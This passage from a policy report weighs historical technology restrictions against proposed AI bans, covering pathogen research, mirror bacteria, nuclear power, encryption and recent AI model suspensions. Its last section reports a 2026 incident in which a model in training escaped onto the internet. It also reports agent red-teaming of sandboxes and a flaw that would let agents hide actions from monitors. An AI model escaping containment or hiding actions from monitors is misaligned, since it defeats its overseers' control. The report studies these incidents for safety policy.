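The pause ended in December 2017, when a government panel began reviewing proposals to create more dangerous versions of germs that could cause a pandemic. Kawaoka's group had been using a system without live virus to identify changes that help bird flu copy itself in mammalian cells. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Kawaoka said the group would now propose testing how those changes affect virus replication. One of the panel's criteria was that no safer method could answer the same question. The epidemiologist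 Marc Lipsitch pointed out that a proposal will always meet this criterion if its question is whether one particular strain can evolve to spread between ferrets, because only the dangerous experiment can answer that. He thought the answer was not very useful anyway, because every natural strain is different.

ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists only four projects that the panel reviewed, compared with the 21 studies that the pause had stopped. The panel approved two, with changes, and rejected the dangerous parts of the other two. The new rules covered only germs likely both to spread uncontrollably and to cause severe disease, which may explain much of the difference.

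A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order covered far more than influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. By July the NIH had suspended more than 40 grants and flagged another 172, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis. At least 22 of the suspended grants were for tuberculosis research. The disease kills about 1.3 million people a year. Most of those projects used standard techniques to study how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and some aimed to weaken it.

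NIH reviewers had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe, but the agency's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them. The NIH defended his decision in a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. It said that officials had asked staff to list every project that might fall under the order, and that staff had been wrong to shorten the list themselves.

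The policy to replace the 2025 suspension took 441 days instead of 120. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, permanently bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function work. An independent board will review borderline proposals. The suspension remains until agencies have written their guidance, due by January 2027, and the reviews are in place. The policy still does not ban privately funded research, and doing so would require further legislation.

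The definition includes making a germ resistant to treatment or changing which species it infects, if this "could result in significant negative societal consequences". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter rules find the wording too vague. The American Society for Microbiology expects the policy to hinder responses to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

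Nobody can tell whether either American pause prevented an outbreak. The 2014 pause at least targeted the experiments people feared, and many of its critics and supporters could agree on what it covered. The 2025 order stopped research on a disease that already kills more than a million people a year, in some cases against the advice of the government's reviewers.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet, but a few scientists used to hope to, partly out of curiosity and partly because such cells could produce mirror-image medicines.

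On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called for nobody to create mirror life. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that they included two Nobel laureates and published a 299-page technical report. Some had previously worked towards creating mirror life. They argued that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. The viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also struggle to attack it.

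The scientists considered a safeguard like the one from the 1970s, which would make the bacteria dependent on nutrients found only in a laboratory. This might prevent an accident, but two of the scientists write in Think Global Health that someone with moderate training in molecular biology could remove the safeguard once such a bacterium existed.

The danger is still theoretical. A mirror bacterium would find less food in nature, and British government advisers have pointed out that its reversed molecules might also make it worse at infecting cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. But there is little reason to take the risk, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living cell. Dialysis patients already take one drug made almost entirely of right-handed amino acids.

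The warning seems to have worked so far. Those who issued it know of nobody who still aims to create mirror bacteria. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement after another meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, and two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have refused to pay for such work, according to ECOticias. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. Under the American policy of July 2026, creating mirror organisms counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that there is still no binding global ban.

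Mirror bacteria are the clearest recent case of scientists stopping work on something before it exists, but their restraint has not yet been seriously tested. In 2024 they thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so they gave up very little by stopping. Holding back may get harder as the science advances. Researchers have already built mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and in 2026 a team in Minnesota assembled a non-mirror synthetic cell that could grow and divide for a few generations. Scientists disagree about how much of this work to restrict, because the same techniques produce medicines.

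### Reflecting sunlight

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for instance with fine particles in the stratosphere. Volcanoes do this too. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. AI Impacts puts the possible benefit of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at about a thousandth of that. These figures assume that it works and doesn't badly disrupt rainfall, but nobody knows whether either is true.

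In 2011, British researchers planned to spray about 150 litres of water from a hose held up by a balloon. They cancelled the test after campaigners objected and it emerged that two people connected with the project had applied for a patent. A Harvard team planned to release up to two kilograms of chalk dust over several flights. In 2021 it called off a dust-free first flight after protests from the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in northern Scandinavia. Harvard ended the project in 2024. That year the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a University of Washington team from spraying sea salt off a retired aircraft carrier, although the city's consultants had found no measurable health risk.

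The tests themselves would have been harmless, so cancelling them prevented no direct damage. Opponents worried that the tests would lead to full-scale geoengineering, which they think governments would use as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. They also think there is no fair way to decide the world's temperature. If a country stopped after decades of spraying, the warming that the spraying had masked would return within a few years.

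Supporters of research reply that a government facing deadly heat may use geoengineering anyway, and without the research it will know less about the side effects. AI Impacts points out that critics object to experiments because nobody has shown that geoengineering is safe, but the evidence is missing partly because they have blocked the experiments. The opposition also stopped the most careful researchers first. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone, and sold "cooling credits". The amounts were tiny, but Make Sunsets had no outside committee reviewing its plans, as Harvard did.

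Governments are still interested in cooling the climate. In 2025 a British agency committed about £57 million to research on it, including some small outdoor tests. Nobody was close to large-scale use, so cancelling the earlier experiments has probably caused no deaths yet. Whether the cancellations made the world safer depends on what governments do in the next few decades.

### Why some pauses worked better

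| Work paused | Who could do it | Money at stake | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small field of specialists | Little until companies formed from 1976 | Better knowledge or containment, with a meeting planned |
| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Any fertility clinic with a skilled biologist | Little until the start-ups of 2025 | Safety and broad consensus, with no test for either |
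| Dangerous virus research, 2014 | Specialised laboratories | Mostly research grants | Adoption of a new policy |
| Dangerous virus research, 2025 | A much wider range of laboratories | Mostly research grants | A new policy within 120 days, which took 441 |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Nobody yet | Almost none | Convincing evidence of safety |
| Solar geoengineering tests | Almost anyone, on a tiny scale | Little so far | None |

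Peer pressure works best when nearly all the people who could do the work know one another. Berg could reach much of the field with a letter and a conference. He Jiankui needed only a few colleagues and a fertility clinic to edit embryos, and the scientists abroad who disapproved had no power over him.

It is harder to judge how commercial pressure would affect a pause, because none of these pauses threatened a large industry. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. Some money was at stake in the recombinant DNA pause. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and the patent eventually earned about $255 million. But the pause didn't threaten the patent, and a few months' delay cost the university almost nothing. An AI company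 that stopped for seven months could lose many of its customers.

Whether a pause ends depends mostly on whether it has a stated condition for ending. The scientists of 1974 scheduled a meeting and resumed soon after it, while the Harvard team waited three years for permission that nobody had the authority to give. But a condition is useful only if someone can meet it. Researchers may be unable to prove that mirror bacteria are safe without making some, so that pause could easily become permanent. That would be no great loss, because people would gain little from mirror bacteria.

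## What do the historical cases show when taken together?

A single case can support almost any view of an AI ban. Scott Aaronson cites nuclear power, and a campaigner can answer with CFCs. Several researchers have collected cases to avoid this problem. Most of them asked whether people can hold back a valuable technology, not whether doing so did any good.

### Technologies that people resisted

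AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones. Jeffrey Heninger studied three: nuclear power, solar geoengineering and human challenge trials.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what the world lost by not pursuing certain technologies. It puts the loss at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year for nuclear power, and at least $1 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives for Covid-19 challenge trials. The death toll for challenge trials looks high, since the group's own summary of the case mentions only "many thousands" of lives.

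AI Impacts concluded that social norms can stop a company as effectively as fines, particularly when regulators enforce them. If Pfizer had infected volunteers without permission, it might have lost its standing in medicine altogether. Restricting a technology's use also slowed its development. Nuclear reactors were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until construction slowed around 1970 and engineers had fewer chances to learn. But norms can collapse quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

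AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases is whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue the technologies. Much of the benefit of nuclear power, for example, goes to people who breathe cleaner air, and they don't pay the power company for it. A company that decides against a reactor therefore gives up much less than society does. AI companies can charge for more of the good their products do, so they have more reason to keep going.

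Matthijs Maas collected a much longer list of cases in the Verfassungsblog essay. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. Maas concludes that restraint has been more common than self-interest would predict.

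The list is good evidence that people don't inevitably build whatever they can. It is weaker evidence that they can stop something because it is dangerous, since many of these projects ended because of cost or infighting. Maas also found that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop before there was anything to sell, when one institution controlled it, and when the public disliked it. In 2022 Maas thought AI lacked these features or had them only weakly. The public has since become much more hostile to AI, but companies now have far more AI products to sell.

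Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, makes a similar case in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She gives the example of strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against it from the 1970s to the 2000s. She also argues that commercial pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

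Heninger disagrees with critics who think a long AI ban would require a worldwide police state because research would otherwise move to countries that allowed it. Inventors in most fields cluster in a few cities, and a cluster that regulation destroys rarely reappears abroad. Other countries find it much easier to copy a technology than to invent one, so preventing an invention takes less force than preventing its spread. Heninger also expects algorithms to improve more slowly once money and talent leave the field.

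This is plausible, but there are exceptions. The Harvard team that couldn't work on the insulin gene at home went to Britain, and China kept building reactors after the United States had nearly stopped. China already has a large AI industry, so researchers there would not have to start from nothing. Heninger's evidence mostly concerns pauses of about 50 years, so it is of little use for judging a permanent ban.

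### The cases side by side

Confidence in the last column refers to whether a restriction did more good or harm. The size of the effect is often much less certain.

| Restriction | Substitute | Estimated harm avoided | Estimated harm added | Did it last? | Overall effect (confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German reactor closures, 2011–23 | Mostly coal and imported power | A small risk of an accident; some waste | Up to about 1,100 deaths a year | Yes | Harmful (high) |
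| Fewer new reactors after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl | Mostly fossil fuels | Perhaps one major accident | One US estimate, adjusted: 750,000 to 1.23 million early deaths | For decades; now weakening | Probably harmful (moderate) |
| Golden Rice | Vitamin A capsules | None shown | A few thousand to tens of thousands of child deaths | Philippines allowed it in 2021; a court stopped it in 2024 | Probably harmful (moderate) |
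| Modified maize in Zambia, 2002 | Other food aid | Almost none | Longer hunger, uncounted | Through the shortage | Harmful (moderate) |
| Thalidomide in the US, 1960–61 | Barbiturates | Several thousand babies with birth defects | Very little | Yes | Beneficial (high) |
| Strict US approval of medicines | Older medicines | 5,000 to 10,000 deaths a decade | 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade | Yes, with faster reviews after 1992 | Probably harmful (low) |
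| No Covid-19 challenge trials in 2020 | Ordinary trials | Risk to a few volunteers | Possibly thousands of deaths | Until 2021 | Unclear |
| DDT on US farms, 1972 | Other insecticides | Damage to wildlife; possibly some cancers | Poisoned farm workers, uncounted | Yes | Probably beneficial (moderate) |
| DDT against malaria in South Africa, 1996 | Another insecticide | Little shown | Some of the 400-odd malaria deaths in 2000 | Until 2000 | Harmful (moderate) |
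| CFCs, 1987 | HFCs and other methods | At least 333,500 deaths by 2060 | Some warming from HFCs, but less than from CFCs | Yes, despite cheating | Beneficial (high) |
| Leaded petrol | Unleaded petrol | Perhaps 120,000 to 1.2 million deaths a year | Little | The 1925 halt did not; later bans did | Beneficial (high) |
| Asbestos in the US, 1989 and 2024 | Other brake linings, plastic pipe | 148 to 202 deaths expected from the 1989 rule; very few from the 2024 one | Unknown harm from substitutes | 1989: no. 2024: so far | Slightly beneficial (low) |
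| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, 1963 | Underground tests | About 200,000 to 1.9 million cancer deaths | Very little | Yes, among signatories | Beneficial (high) |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1970 | Protection by allies | Unknown | Attackers may have felt safer invading disarmed countries | Mostly | Probably beneficial (low) |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Other weapons | Unknown | None known | The Soviet Union cheated | Unclear |
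| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Other weapons | Unknown | None known | Mostly; Syria cheated | Probably beneficial (moderate) |
| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | Other weapons | Up to 5,800 casualties a year by 2013 | Weaker borders, unmeasured | Five members left by 2026 | Probably beneficial (moderate) |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Older medicines | Probably none | Possibly a few deaths from delay | Seven months, then strict rules | Little effect (moderate) |
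| Babies from edited embryos, 2015 | Embryo testing | Unknown harm to children | Very little so far | One known breach | Probably beneficial (low) |
| Virus research, 2014 | Safer methods for some questions | Unknown | 21 studies lost funding | Three years | Unclear |
| Pathogen research, 2025 | Often none | Unknown | Delay to at least 22 tuberculosis projects | Now a permanent funding rule | Unclear |
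| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Ordinary chemistry | Unknown, possibly enormous | Almost none | So far | Probably beneficial (low) |
| Outdoor geoengineering tests | None | None directly | None yet | Mostly | Unclear |

Eleven of these restrictions probably did more good than harm, and six did more harm. The other six had little effect or an unclear one. So the general claim that opposing technology makes things worse is false. The benefits of the successes may also be larger than the harms of the failures. Even at the lowest figure in the table, ending leaded petrol would make up for 1.23 million early deaths in a little over ten years.

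The harmful restrictions were on reactors, Golden Rice, food aid, new medicines and DDT in houses, all of which protected people from something worse, such as coal smoke, hunger or disease. Most of the successful restrictions targeted dangerous things whose uses, if any, could be met in other ways. Advanced AI might be both dangerous and a protection against other dangers, so this pattern doesn't settle whether it should be banned.

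People can also believe that most restrictions are harmful and still support one on AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. On the If Anyone Builds It site, they suggest that a society worried about losing progress could speed up other fields, such as by building more nuclear plants and letting biochemists do more experiments.

### Why the count could mislead

People tend to forget technologies that nobody built. Few remember Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan for missile defences in space, which Maas lists among abandoned technologies. Maas thinks this makes restraint look rarer than it is. It also hides some of the harm restraint does, because nobody can count the patients an undeveloped medicine would have cured.

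Disasters that didn't happen are just as hard to count. Researchers can estimate how many American babies escaped injury from thalidomide, but only because the drug was on sale in West Germany. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would leave no country for comparison. If nothing terrible happened, supporters and opponents would disagree about whether the ban had worked or there had never been any danger.

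Analysts even disagree about whether it is easier to see the mistake of restricting too much or too little. The EEA, the European Union's environment agency, wrote that the costs of prevention are usually obvious and immediate, while the costs of inaction come later and are spread more widely. AI Impacts' point that regulators rarely get blamed for delay suggests that the harm from restricting too much is harder to see. Both can be right, because a factory owner notices the cost of new equipment, while a patient may never hear of a delayed drug.

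The results also depend on what counts as a restriction. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and agreed about only four. They accepted a case only if a government had acted and scientists were at least 67% confident that the suspected danger didn't exist. About a third of the 88 involved real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled.

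Under this definition, a restriction on a small but real danger is never a false alarm, however many deaths the restriction causes. Germany's reactor closures would not count, because reactors do sometimes melt down. Hansen and Tickner also note that the long halt in American reactor construction wasn't an official ban. They exclude the scare over the MMR vaccine because no government restricted the vaccine, even though fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Their conclusion that false alarms are rare therefore applies only to government restrictions on dangers that turned out not to be real.

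Two of their four false alarms weren't restrictions. In 1971 the US government encouraged farmers to plant more maize because it expected a crop disease to return, and in 1976 it began vaccinating the population against a flu epidemic that never came. The other two were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin and regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation.

Analysts also choose cases that suit their question. AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had resisted, so its collection can't show how often resistance fails. The EEA's first volume contained only warnings that governments had ignored. Even without bias from researchers, people are more likely to remember a restriction that went very well or very badly.

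Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* covers 224 statistical studies of treaties between three or more countries. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their members intended. In other fields, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to help, while oversight and transparency did not. That is discouraging for an AI treaty that relies on inspections alone. But statistical studies usually need countries or periods to compare, so they are poorly suited to evaluating a treaty that every country joined or one meant to prevent something that has never happened.

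### What helps a restriction succeed?

A restriction is more likely to do good if people have a safer substitute and lose little by switching. It is more likely to last if there are few producers, the harm is visible and armies don't much want the product. A restriction can last without doing good, as Germany's reactor closures did. A restriction on something harmful can also end quickly, as the halt on leaded petrol did in the 1920s.

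A weapon's military value may matter most in determining whether a ban on it works. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compared attempts to control weapons since ancient times. It found that bans work best when the weapon seems horrible compared with its usefulness, the rule is simple, and only a few countries have to agree. Governments must also be able to obey the rule and check on one another. Whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference. Two earlier studies, by Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, also found that countries rarely give up a uniquely effective weapon.

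Present language models and superintelligence score quite differently on these features.

| Feature | Banning present language models | Banning superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Safer substitute | Mixed: people and older software can do much of the work, but more slowly | Fairly good: existing models and specialised systems, though they can't do everything people hope for |
| Few producers | Poor: anyone can copy an open-weight model | Good for now, but worse as algorithms improve |
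| Visible harm | Mixed: there are identifiable victims, but the causes are disputed | Poor: the worst harm can't appear until somebody builds one |
| Small benefit lost | Poor: hundreds of millions of people use them | Unknown: possibly enormous, or nothing if it kills everyone |
| Weak military value | Poor: armies can use them for planning and analysis | Very poor, if a country could control it |

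A ban on present models would face most of the difficulties that defeated past restrictions and would take away benefits people already enjoy. A ban on superintelligence looks more promising. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would preserve some of the substitutes by encouraging AI research for particular purposes, such as medicine, as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

A ban that came too late would probably lose the advantage of having few producers. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes rules that would restrict training stronger models but let people run existing ones. If a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, though, inspectors would also have to monitor small groups of chips that could run it.

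Two of the scores for superintelligence depend on how dangerous people think it is. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can benefit from a superintelligence that kills everyone, so a ban would sacrifice nothing. A general who agreed with them would not want a superintelligence, but one who expected to control it might consider it the most valuable weapon ever made. The history of weapons bans gives little reason to expect restraint from a government that believes this.

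Scharre and Lamberth found that bans on new weapons work better when they describe a weapon's purpose than when they rely on technical details that may change. For example, countries agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently but still allow lasers that dazzle them temporarily. By that standard, the British bill's test of whether a system could overpower the state should stay useful longer than the Sanders–Casar bill's compute limit.

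### Is AI too different for history to help?

Scharre and Lamberth write that a promise to use "no AI" in war would be like a promise in the late 19th century to use no industrial technology. This is a good argument against banning AI in general, but it is less convincing against a narrower ban, since governments did restrict particular products of industrial chemistry, such as poison gas.

Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons have one purpose, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. They also note that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that experts disagree about the danger. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology because both could cause irreversible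 catastrophes, but notes that AI spreads much faster once developers release a model's weights.

Hatz replies that such differences can make a comparison useful. If inspectors can't track software the way they track uranium, for instance, governments may decide to track chips. The failure of the Baruch Plan is also a warning against proposals that would lock in one country's lead. This is a fair defence of studying history, but Hatz included only works that made recommendations for AI based on nuclear history. Writers who thought there was nothing to learn from it were unlikely to qualify. Nuclear history also happened only once, so nobody can know which of its outcomes were due to luck.

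AI Impacts raises a more serious difficulty, which is that stopping most AI systems would not be enough if a single one could endanger everyone. Two nuclear plants, by contrast, are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a country that prevents most of them from being built has prevented most of the risk. Many people consider the Non-Proliferation Treaty a success even though nine countries have nuclear weapons, but a superintelligence treaty with nine exceptions could fail completely.

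Mirror bacteria are the closest comparison if a single AI system could cause a catastrophe, although nobody has seriously tested the restraint on creating them yet. Medicines and nuclear power, where excessive caution probably caused many deaths, are more useful comparisons if the harm from AI would build up gradually and leave time to correct mistakes.

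## What happened when language models and other software were restricted?

Software is harder to restrict than a nuclear reactor because anyone can copy a program in seconds and send it abroad. Restrictions on language models in 2023 and 2026 lasted only a few weeks each. American export controls on strong encryption lasted for decades, but people got around them, largely by copying.

### Encryption as a weapon

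During the Cold War the US government put encryption on its munitions list, along with tanks and missiles, and required a licence to export it. This mattered little to most companies until the early 1990s, when software makers wanted to sell products that protected messages and, soon afterwards, card payments. The government wanted to keep reading foreign communications. In 1992 it agreed to make some programs easier to export, provided their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

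A key is a secret number that somebody without it can find by trying every possibility. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles that number. The international version of Netscape's web browser used 40-bit keys, while the American version used 128-bit keys, which have 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many possibilities. In August 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez found the key to one message from the international version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a couple of larger computers.

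By then strong encryption had left the United States. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, since officials were much less willing to stop a book at the border than a disk. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed source code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

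Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government because it said he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the Constitution, and two of three appeal judges agreed in 1999. The appeal court agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules first, so the courts never settled the question. The ruling might not help someone who published a language model's parameters, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way programmers read source code.

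Commercial demand probably did as much as the courts to loosen the export rules. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so American companies could reasonably complain that the rules were losing them customers without keeping encryption from anyone. In January 2000 the government let them export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review.

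After the rule ended, many web servers still accepted weak "export-grade" encryption so that old foreign browsers could connect, and few administrators switched it off. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack in which somebody intercepting a connection tricks both ends into using an export-grade key. Breaking the key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. More than a third of secure websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the National Security Agency's. Researchers found two similar attacks, Logjam and DROWN, over the following year.

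The controls did help the government, because for several years most people outside North America used browsers whose encryption an intelligence agency could break. What the agencies learned that way is secret, so outsiders can't compare it with the damage the controls did. But a National Research Council committee, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

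Encryption is a poor comparison for training a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of chips, but a much better one for a model that somebody has already published.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante said OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and had no apparent legal basis for using so much of it in training. ChatGPT also made false statements about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. Eleven days earlier, a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details. OpenAI responded to the order by blocking access from Italy.

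ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had met most of the Garante's terms. The company explained more clearly how it used personal data and gave Europeans, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or were at least 13 and had a parent's consent. OpenAI said it could not yet correct false statements in the model, so it offered to erase the information instead. It could add stricter age checks later. The block worked like a moratorium with conditions that one company could meet in a month, but those conditions concerned privacy rather than the model's capabilities.

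The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block to study how much programmers relied on ChatGPT. For *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy with that in other European countries over the same days. Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days, then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks, such as the Tor network, which hides a user's location.

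The fall is too large to be explained by the loss of a useful tool alone. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, people with ChatGPT took 40% less time. If programming were similar, losing ChatGPT would reduce output by 40% only if every programmer had been using it for everything, and in early 2023 most were not. Some of the rest of the fall may be time people spent looking for a way around the block, and some may be chance, since the estimate covers only two days.

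Kreitmeir and Raschky's next paper on Italy's ChatGPT block, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and measured both the quantity and quality of their code. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer spent time fixing a 2023 model's wrong answers. Experienced programmers got less done on routine tasks. The results from this larger sample don't support the claim that the block halved programmers' productivity.

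Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues (2025) found that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the block. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares also widened, which usually means investors have less information. In an earlier version of the paper, shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than shares in the least exposed. That is a large difference for a four-week interruption, unless investors expected the block to last much longer.

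### Eighteen days without Fable

The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 was much more abrupt. The order arrived at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required the company to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The legal basis was the Export Administration Regulations, as Dasgupta (2026) explains in *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*. The same regulations have covered commercial encryption since 1996.

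Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. Fable had gone on general release that week, while Anthropic still tightly limited access to Mythos, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable with some safeguards removed. Older Claude models stayed available. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that their software might be sending requests to the blocked models without anyone having chosen that. It called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

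The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The company had seen a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that rival models could also find. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, companies could release almost nothing new. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a law with a fair and transparent process. This account comes only from Anthropic, which had just lost its best product.

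*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. They had lasted 18 days. Nobody appears to have measured how much the restrictions harmed customers, who could use other models, or to have shown that the order prevented an attack. The episode shows that a government can have a model withdrawn worldwide almost at once if one company holds all the copies.

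### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI interrupted its own work twice in the following months. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers and actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face breach in July and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning stayed on hold after the two weeks ended.

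OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly and monitored many more of them. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This safety measure is expensive, though far less so than stopping. Customers hardly had to wait, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September, according to Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026).

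On 20 September a model in training got onto the internet through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI permanently ended that training run. It also paused training, evaluation and most tool use for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reported. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

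During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. It had cut most of the connections between those environments and the internet after July but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. Earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other flaws in a review, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the evaluators had not verified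 this.

The pauses are some of the only direct evidence of what AI developers learn by stopping. People found and fixed real faults, but the work done in August did not prevent the escape in September, so two weeks was not enough. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, says that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier run of reinforcement learning before continuing it.

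It is hard to tell whether rivals gained from the September pause. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, in the middle of the pause, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. But Anthropic must have done most of the training before the pause, so the release date is little evidence that it gained from it.

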